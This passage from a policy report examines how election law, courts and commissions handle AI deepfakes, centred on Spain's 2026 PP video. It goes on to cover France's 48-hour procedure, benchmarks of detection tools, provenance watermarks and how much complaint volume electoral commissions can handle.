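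This duty requires platforms to run a decent system, not to decide correctly about every post, so it largely avoids X Corp.'s objection that California's removal rule was unworkable. But it gives a candidate very little help with a particular video. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over Romania's election on 17 December 2024, eleven days after the court had annulled the vote.

The Act relies on complaints to deal with individual posts. Anyone can report illegal content, and a platform that knows about it and doesn't act can become liable. A platform that removes a post has to give the user reasons and allow an appeal, and the user can then go to an independent dispute body. California's AB 2655 didn't give users these protections.

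But the Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU law or national law, so a platform's duty to remove an election deepfake depends on whether the country concerned has banned it.

### Six deepfaked confessions in Spain

The PP had been experimenting with AI for some time. Ara's *Political communication* reports that party headquarters had created a team to work only with AI, to help it reach young people on social media. An earlier video used AI to link Socialist corruption with the Dominican Republic. The party deleted it after the Dominican government protested, according to Diario Digital's *España pide perdón a República Dominicana por video vergonzoso del PP* (2025).

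The October 2026 video recreated the faces and voices of six people (Barrionuevo, *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE*, 2026). They included Begoña Gómez, the wife of the Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero. Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes the recreated figures appearing to admit to taking kickbacks and paying for sex. The fake Gómez talked about getting a university post thanks to her husband's job, and the fake Zapatero talked about hiding jewellery in a safe. Both lines alluded to real investigations, in which Gómez and Zapatero deny wrongdoing.

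A notice at the bottom of the video, in tiny and nearly transparent letters, stated that AI had created it. The party released the video on its social media channels, and within days it had almost two million views.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **22 October** | The PP defends the video as satire. |
| **23 October** | Leire Díez, a former Socialist party member shown in the video, goes to court. |
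| **28 October** | Sánchez confirms that Gómez has filed a complaint. |
| **17 November** | The press reports that a court has summoned the PP to a conciliation hearing with Díez. |
| **19 November** | The Central Electoral Board rejects the Socialists' complaint. |
| **29 November** | Spain votes. |
| **3 December** | The press reports that a judge has refused to admit Gómez's complaint. |

El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026) reported that the party invoked a right to satire. Borja Sémper, a PP spokesman, said it would be a problem if the party had tried to pass the characters off as real, but that everyone could see it was exposing Socialist hypocrisy. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, replied that people unused to AI could easily mistake the video for reality.

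Both men had a stake in the answer. The newspaper El País asked nine legal experts, and most thought the video was legal because it carried a label and its overall tone was satirical. One of them, the law professor Íñigo Navarro, said that, given the context, everyone knew those people had not said those things. He is probably right about people who follow politics and watched the whole video, but a voter who saw only ten seconds of the fake Gómez in a group chat would have had much less context.

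### What the Electoral Board and the courts did

Díez demanded the video's immediate removal and accused the PP of defamation and digital identity theft. More than three weeks later, a civil court in Madrid had only summoned the party to conciliation, according to Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026). Conciliation is an attempt at a settlement, which Spanish law generally requires before a private person can prosecute someone for defamation. The court had not ruled on the video, and no outcome of the hearing appears to be public.

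The Socialists took their complaint to the Central Electoral Board, which supervises Spanish elections. Aduriz (2026), in *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado*, reported that the Board considered that the video did not breach the principle of transparency that parties must observe, and saw no reason to send the recording to prosecutors. El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026) describes the complaint as dismissed. El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado, rechaza el recurso del PSOE* (2026) says the Board declined to admit it, which would normally mean that the Board never judged the merits. The reasoning Aduriz reports suggests that it did consider them, at least briefly.

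At the same time, the Board opened proceedings against the PP's secretary general, Miguel Tellado, for asking people to vote for his party outside the permitted period. It could act on a premature request for votes but not on invented confessions attributed to his opponents, as one would expect of a body that enforces campaign procedure. Spanish electoral law had no specific provision for AI, which an El País headline quoted in Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra un vídeo* (2026) describes as a "novedoso instrumento" (novel tool).

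Gómez complained of identity theft. Sánchez confirmed the complaint in an interview (Cruz Martín, 2026, *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo*), and the PP responded by asking whether the Socialists had also reported Díez. Gómez's lawyer argued that the PP had made her say things she would never say, solely to humiliate her.

The judge, María de Torres, rejected this. According to Barrionuevo (2026), in *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*, she found no sign of harassment and held that the video was protected as political criticism, even though it attributed a false statement to Gómez. Rodríguez Corchado (2026), in *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*, adds that the judge noted that Gómez had continued to take part in the Socialist campaign.

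Spain's Criminal Code punishes people who use someone's image in an advertisement without consent if this causes harassment or humiliation. If Gómez relied on that provision, it was relevant that she had carried on campaigning. But it has no bearing on whether the video misled voters, which is what would matter under an election law. By the time the press reported the decision, the PP was already in talks with the far-right party Vox about forming a government.

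The earlier video came down because a foreign government complained. No court or regulator is known to have ordered any change to this one, even a bigger label, before the vote.

### Did the video break EU law?

Regulation 2024/900 was of little use here. Its main purpose is to tell voters who is behind an advertisement, and everyone knew who was behind this one. The party had also used its own channels, so the advertisement could reach two million views despite the lack of a market for paid advertisements.

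The AI Act is more relevant. The PP could argue that the video wasn't legally a deepfake, because nobody would believe that six Socialists had all confessed. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's test is whether the content would appear authentic to a person, and López had a point about viewers who don't know what AI can do. If the video was a deepfake, the party had to disclose that, even if the video was satire.

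Nearly transparent letters are hard to call clear and distinguishable. The concession for satire lets a party choose a less intrusive notice, such as a short line in the corner or at the start, but a notice that most people can't read is barely a disclosure. On the reported facts, the PP probably fell short of Article 50. The Electoral Board's finding doesn't settle this, because the Board applied a separate transparency principle for parties. No penalty under the AI Act over the video appears to be public.

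Even a stricter reading would have given the Socialists only a legible label. South Australia's ban would have prohibited the video because the people in it had not consented, and Brazil's electoral court could have ordered its removal within a day. But Canada's new offence would not have protected Gómez or Zapatero, because it covers candidates, party leaders and election officials, not a prime minister's wife or a former prime minister.

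### France's 48-hour procedure

France has had a much faster procedure since December 2018. In the three months before the month of a national or European election, a candidate, a party, a prosecutor or anyone else with an interest can ask a judge in Paris to stop false information from spreading online. The judge has 48 hours to decide, and an appeal court has another 48. The order applies to platforms and other internet companies, so the applicant doesn't have to find an anonymous author first.

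To meet the test, a claim must be an inaccurate or misleading allegation of fact that could distort the vote, and its spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. Before the law took effect, France's Constitutional Council narrowed it by requiring that both the falsity and the danger to the vote be obvious, and by ruling that the law can't be used against opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies or mere exaggeration.

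Its best-known case came just before the European election of May 2019. Christophe Castaner, the interior minister, had tweeted that May Day protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. Videos suggested they had entered the grounds to escape police and tear gas. Two left-wing politicians asked the court to make Twitter remove the post. The court refused, finding that the minister had exaggerated something that really happened, that nobody had shown bots or other artificial means were spreading the tweet, and that voters could read many articles contradicting it.

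Candidates have hardly used the procedure since, and the 2019 ruling helps explain why. A politician's own post will nearly always fail the test, because real followers share it. A network of fake accounts is the obvious target, but an applicant would have to prove within two days that they were fake, using data that mostly belongs to the platform. The strict test has protected a lot of ordinary political speech, but it also means the law has hardly been tried against the kind of campaign it was written for.

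A complaint about the Spanish video would probably have failed under the French law too. Although the images were AI-generated, the word "artificial" in that law refers to how a claim spreads, and the PP posted the video to its followers. The party would also have argued that the video was parody. But a French judge would have ruled within two days, whereas Díez was still waiting for a conciliation hearing in Madrid more than three weeks later.

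## Detection tools, proof of origin and the capacity of election commissions

A French judge has 48 hours to rule on a false claim, and South Australia's commissioner gives advertisers two hours to reply on polling day. An official who receives a suspicious video may have to decide in that time whether it was made with AI, whether what it conveys is false, and who is responsible for it. Detection software can help only with the first question.

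Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would flag the Republican video of James Talarico, although the words were his own. It would also clear an authentic Indian speech that someone had cut to reverse its meaning, an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026). *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mentions another difficult case, an authentic image with a deceptive caption.

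### How detectors work and why they fail

A detector scores each file, and the user chooses a threshold above which to treat a file as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic files.

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) groups video detectors by the evidence they use. Some look for faint patterns that a generator leaves in the pixels. Some rely on features that a general-purpose image model extracts from each frame. Others look for unnatural changes between frames. The newest use a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, to judge whether the video is AI-generated and sometimes to explain the answer.

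Ordinary campaign videos cause problems for all of these detection methods. Social media platforms compress uploads, which destroys much of the fine detail that contains the pixel patterns. New generators leave different traces from the ones a detector learned to recognise. Real cameras also produce effects, such as blurring while the lens focuses, that can resemble an AI generator's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70 per cent of them AI-manipulated, after putting every video through simulated social media compression. When they set the thresholds so that each detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of authentic videos, none caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes. One of the leading detectors, D3, caught 74 per cent at its normal setting, but also flagged 44 per cent of the authentic videos.

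Compression caused much of the decline in detector performance. WaveRep, another leading detector, scored 0.93 on uncompressed videos but close to 0.5 after five rounds of compression, on a scale where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The test was harsh, since six in ten of the videos went through at least five rounds and much of the footage showed crime, disasters or war. A commission that obtained the advertiser's original file would have better evidence, but a clip that has passed through several platforms and group chats may be in much the same condition as the test videos.

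*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on material closer to politics: five-second clips of one person making a statement, giving an interview or speaking to the camera. Its 2,420 fakes were generated with seven recent video models. One detector that scored 94 out of 100 on an older collection of fakes scored 50 on these, which is no better than chance, and the best detector scored 70. All nine were trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019, so the result mainly shows how quickly detectors become outdated.

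People did little better, recognising 52.6 per cent of the fakes and mistaking 24 per cent of the real clips for fakes. They watched without sound, and a voter who knows a candidate's voice might have noticed more.

Commercial detectors get more regular updates, but their quality varies widely. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested several on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best image tool, Reality Defender, was right 93.5 per cent of the time. In an earlier, well-known test on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, no commercial system had reached 90 per cent, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). But four of the nine image tools Lin and colleagues tried scored below 65 per cent, although several companies advertised 98 per cent or more. All three tools they tried on video were less accurate than labelling every video fake would have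 been.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial detectors on 79 difficult fake images and 21 authentic photographs. The detectors caught between 25 and 99 per cent of the fakes. The two that caught the most wrongly flagged three and two of the authentic photographs. The other three flagged none, but missed about two-thirds or more of the fakes.

A detection tool's measured accuracy can vary greatly with the images used to test it. Hive's tool correctly classified about 84 per cent of the political images in a 2025 test, but only 45 per cent of the difficult images in a 2026 test. A commission should therefore test a tool on compressed campaign material from its own country before buying it.

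A small election office may not be able to rely on a chatbot instead. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves.

### Why most flags can be wrong

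When AI-generated files are rare, a detector that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the files it flags. Even a small error rate among many authentic files produces many false positives, which can outnumber the correct detections.

Before measuring AI use in American campaigns, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their tool, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 170 AI-generated images and 170 others. Missed AI images made up 16.5 per cent of all 340 and false positives 5.2 per cent, so the tool caught about 67 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the others.

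Now suppose a commission ran the same tool on 10,000 campaign images, of which 600 were AI-generated.

| | AI-generated | Not AI-generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 980 | 1,380 |
| **Not flagged** | 200 | 8,420 | 8,620 |
| **Total** | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

About seven in ten of the flagged images would be false positives. If the commission asked platforms to remove every flagged image, they would take down far more authentic images than fakes.

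This calculation assumes that 6 per cent of the images are AI-generated, that the tool has the same error rates on them as in the check, and that the check's labels were correct. The second assumption can't hold for the 104,562 images that Gueorguieva and colleagues later collected. The tool flagged only 6.1 per cent of them, but a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would have produced more flags than that even if the tool had caught no AI images. Its false-positive rate on campaign images must have been lower, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how many of the study's results were wrong.

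A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more fakes. Suppose the 10,000 files were videos and the detector performed at the upper limit Liu and colleagues found, catching 15 per cent of fakes while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of authentic videos. It would catch 90 of the 600 fakes and wrongly flag 94 authentic videos.

Detectors are more useful when there is already reason to suspect an image. If half of the images that people complained about were AI-generated, as in the original check, about 87 per cent of the flags would be correct. That would justify asking the publisher for the original file and an explanation, but not imposing a fine. A commission that searches for violations itself, as South Korea's does, must be more careful because it examines far more innocent material.

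### Watermarks and signed records

Provenance data is a different kind of evidence because somebody deliberately adds it when making or editing a file. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the two main forms, Content Credentials and watermarks. Content Credentials are records attached to a file, in which the camera or software signs a digital fingerprint of the file along with details of how it was made. If someone later alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the image or sound itself that matching software can recognise.

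A valid AI watermark is strong evidence that the corresponding generator made the content, and it can settle a disclosure case without the guesswork described above. But a missing watermark proves almost nothing, because not every generator adds one. A signed record is easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it and a platform may discard it when processing an upload. Watermarks can survive more copying, but heavy editing may damage them.

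Deshmukh and colleagues stress that both methods depend on voluntary adoption, though some governments now require their use. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generators, and Gueorguieva and colleagues describe a Colorado law that requires deepfakes to carry metadata naming the tool and the time of creation. These rules will help with campaigns that use mainstream tools and publish under their own names. Someone who wants to deceive voters anonymously can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output or try to strip the metadata. Lin and colleagues warn that labels could then make matters worse by persuading people that unmarked content is trustworthy.

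Provenance data also doesn't establish whether a claim is true. An actor can lie about a mayor's vote in front of a camera that signs every frame, and the signature will show only that nobody has changed the recording since.

Proof of origin may be most useful for protecting authentic material. A candidate who signs all her official videos lets journalists quickly check whether a supposed statement came from her campaign. A signed recording from a phone could also help a witness prove that a politician said something. But few cameras sign their recordings, and a source who leaks a recording may not want to reveal when it was made or on what device.

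### Finding the publisher

Vijay Rangarajan, the chief executive of Britain's Electoral Commission, said in October 2026 that finding the people behind a deepfake usually takes weeks or months, if it is possible at all. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the Commission has therefore adopted what Rangarajan calls a "perpetrator neutral" approach. The Commission aims to warn the affected candidate or party within three hours of a deepfake's appearance and looks for the culprit later.

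Investigators sometimes find the person responsible. Darapaneni and colleagues report that American authorities identified the political consultant behind the robocalls that cloned Biden's voice and fined him $6 million. He was in the United States, within their reach, and telephone companies keep records of calls. An anonymous account on a foreign platform may leave an election commission much less evidence to follow.

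AI companies can sometimes see activity that an election commission can't. Ahmed describes an operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. OpenAI could trace the operation because the operatives used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record of what they did.

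Even when investigators trace material to its source, the finding may do little to help enforce a truth-in-political-advertising law. South Australia's commissioner can ask a party for a retraction, but he can't expect one from an Iranian intelligence service. Officials can more easily reach the outlets that printed the stories and the platforms that carried them. A law that lets officials correct or remove material without first identifying its author can help voters before election day, while a criminal investigation continues.

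### When a politician calls an authentic recording fake

The same weaknesses in detection and tracing increase the liar's dividend. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan in which Ardol, a political figure, tweeted that a damaging recording of him was AI-generated. He argued that samples of his voice were publicly available and that the technology was now good enough to imitate it. Public investigations established that the recording was authentic.

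Most people rejected his claim, pointing to inside jokes and local slang in the recording that they thought AI could not produce at the time. His denial apparently deceived fewer people than actual deepfakes did. But people trusted his tweet less, and were less certain about it, than a tweet involving a real deepfake.

Some of that distrust was probably directed at Ardol, which would be a reasonable response to a false denial. The uncertainty is more worrying, because a politician in his position only needs to leave enough supporters unsure. The evidence comes from one case in a country at war, so it is a weak guide to how voters elsewhere would react. The clues people used are also becoming less reliable as AI voices improve.

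Other evidence suggests that viewers could believe such denials even when a video is real. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 212 students and 13 AI specialists judged 22 videos and mistook about one in three of the authentic ones for AI-generated. The specialists did no better than the students.

Detection tools could make it easier for politicians to dismiss authentic recordings as fake. If a politician runs an authentic recording through several tools, one may well flag it as AI-generated, and he can then publish that result as proof. A commission that relied on a single tool could mistakenly endorse his claim.

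Officials therefore need evidence from outside the file. They can ask for the longest available version, look for other recordings of the event and check whether the politician was there. If they still can't tell, they should say that the recording is unverified. The denial itself may sometimes break a truth law, because a campaign advertisement that calls an authentic recording AI-generated makes a false statement of fact. The same claim at a press conference would probably fall outside such a law because it isn't an advertisement.

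### How many complaints can a commission decide?

These checks take time, and the Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA) was already short of time in 2022. It aimed to resolve most complaints within five business days but usually missed its targets, even with a senior solicitor on loan from the attorney-general's department and other government lawyers on call. Sherry, the commissioner, told InDaily that his office "didn't have enough people" to manage the complaints.

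A simple model shows what would happen with more of them. Suppose *c* complaints arrive each day during a campaign of *T* days. The commission can decide *d* complaints a day, but each one must first wait *w* days for evidence and a reply. If complaints arrive at a steady rate, then:

share decided before the vote = (the smaller of *c* and *d*) × (*T* − *w*) ÷ (*c* × *T*)

There were 117 allegations of misleading advertising in 2022. Assuming that campaign lasted 28 days, the length in ECSA's timetable for 2026, *c* is about 4.2 allegations a day. Five business days is a week, so *w* is seven days. The capacity of five decisions a day is invented, because the commission doesn't publish a figure.

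The table starts with these inputs and then multiplies the complaints by ten. Each later row keeps the changes above it and adds another. The improvements in the last four rows are also invented.

| Scenario | Complaints decided | Share of all complaints | Share of those needing a full ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 volume: 117 complaints** | 88 | 75% | 75% |
| **Ten times as many: 1,170 complaints** | 105 | 9% | 9% |
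| **Staff reject half on arrival** | 690 | 59% | 18% |
| **Each ruling covers three near-identical versions** | 900 | 77% | 54% |
| **Drafting tools double the pace to ten rulings a day** | 1,024 | 88% | 75% |
| **The wait falls from seven days to two** | 1,128 | 96% | 93% |

At the 2022 volume, the commission has enough capacity, and it leaves a quarter of the complaints undecided only because they arrive in the last week. At ten times that volume, the main limit is the number of rulings the commission can make. Doubling the pace of rulings alone would raise the share of complaints decided from 9 to only 18 per cent.

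The real results would be worse than these, because complaints tend to bunch near the end of a campaign and many people vote before polling day. At the 2022 volume, the commission would have decided only half of all the campaign's complaints by the time early voting opened, a week before the 2026 election.

### Triage, copies and drafting

The commission could plausibly reject half of the complaints on arrival, since it took no action on about four-fifths of the 2022 allegations. Some complainants ignored the instructions on the form or never explained what was misleading, and a junior official could return those complaints the same day. Others looked weak only after the advertiser had replied. As the last column shows, triage improves the total more than it helps with difficult cases, so the commission would have to deal first with the complaints most likely to affect votes.

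Software can help officials find the material that deserves attention. During the May 2026 local elections, Britain's Electoral Commission used AI to scan about three million posts. Ball reports that the system flagged 147, which staff then examined, and that the Commission referred 10 of them to social media companies or the police. Fewer than one in ten flagged posts was serious enough to refer, but a small team can review 147 posts.

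Britain's Electoral Commission said before the pilot that a human analyst would review every flagged item. The Commission can ask a platform to remove a post but can't remove one itself. The published figures don't show how many misleading posts the system missed or how often it met the three-hour target.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact used AI to help with the harder question of whether claims were true. *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (Full Fact, 2026) describes how the charity's tools monitored many candidates' social media accounts for claims to check. The tools helped it spot a statistic about youth unemployment from a candidate for the Welsh parliament. People checked the statistic and found it was incorrect, and the candidate's party, Plaid Cymru, deleted it after the fact check.

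Orders that also cover near-identical versions of an advertisement, as in Brazil, would save time when a campaign changes only the colour or the voice. Software can match these versions to the original. But if the campaign corrects the false figure that led to the order, the order should no longer apply.

A language model could help with the paperwork by setting out the claim, the complainant's evidence and the advertiser's reply, then drafting a decision and a retraction. Arizona State University describes a simpler tool at Britain's Electoral Commission that drafts newsletters for staff to review and correct. Rulings need more careful review than newsletters, and a commissioner who approves dozens of drafts a day may stop reading them properly. To reduce that risk, a commission could have the tool quote the evidence for each finding and record how often the commissioner changes a draft.

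None of these tools shortens the wait for a reply. ECSA said it could decide fairly quickly once it had all the information, but that getting the information caused delays beyond its control. Advertisers also argued over the wording or placement of retractions, which sometimes delayed the retractions by several days. A fixed deadline for replies would need no new technology, but it would be harder on an independent candidate than on a party with lawyers, so the commission should be able to extend it for a good reason.

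### Why complaints may grow more slowly than content

A tenfold increase in AI-generated content need not produce ten times as many complaints. Before a commission hears about a misleading video, somebody has to see it, suspect that it is false, care enough to act and find proof. Rival parties do much of this work in South Australia, and their staff can review only a limited amount of material. They may also ignore a false video with only 40 views. If a campaign makes 500 versions of one advertisement, its opponents can make a single complaint about the claim those versions share.

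In Britain, exposure to AI-generated content about politicians was far more common than official action against it. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reports a survey for the think tank Demos in which 30 per cent of voters said they had seen AI-generated or deepfake content about a candidate or politician before the May elections. Opinium, the pollster, gives the sample as 2,005 adults in *AI, elections and online misinformation*. If 30 per cent is roughly right, millions of people saw such content, yet the Commission referred only 10 posts. The size of the gap is uncertain because many people may have seen the same few videos, much of the content was probably harmless, and respondents can't reliably tell what is AI-generated.

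Past growth in complaints has been substantial but not explosive. ECSA recorded 218 alleged breaches of all kinds at the 2022 state election, up from 85 in 2018, according to its election report. InDaily reported a 54 per cent increase in complaints at council elections over the same four years. Both comparisons predate convincing AI video, so they can't show how it affects the number of complaints.

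AI could also make complaining easier. A campaign could use a chatbot to find possible errors in every post by its opponents and write a complaint about each. South Australia requires complainants to use an online form and provide proof, which will deter some people, but a chatbot can fill in the form. A commission could reduce its workload by grouping complaints from the same party and asking the party to rank them.

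Slow growth in complaints would protect a commission from overload but leave many false advertisements unchallenged. South Korea searches for them, which finds thousands more but requires hundreds of staff. Rangarajan doubts that his organisation is the right one to monitor social media on a large scale. He told the October panel that others could do it better, provided the Commission could use what they found.
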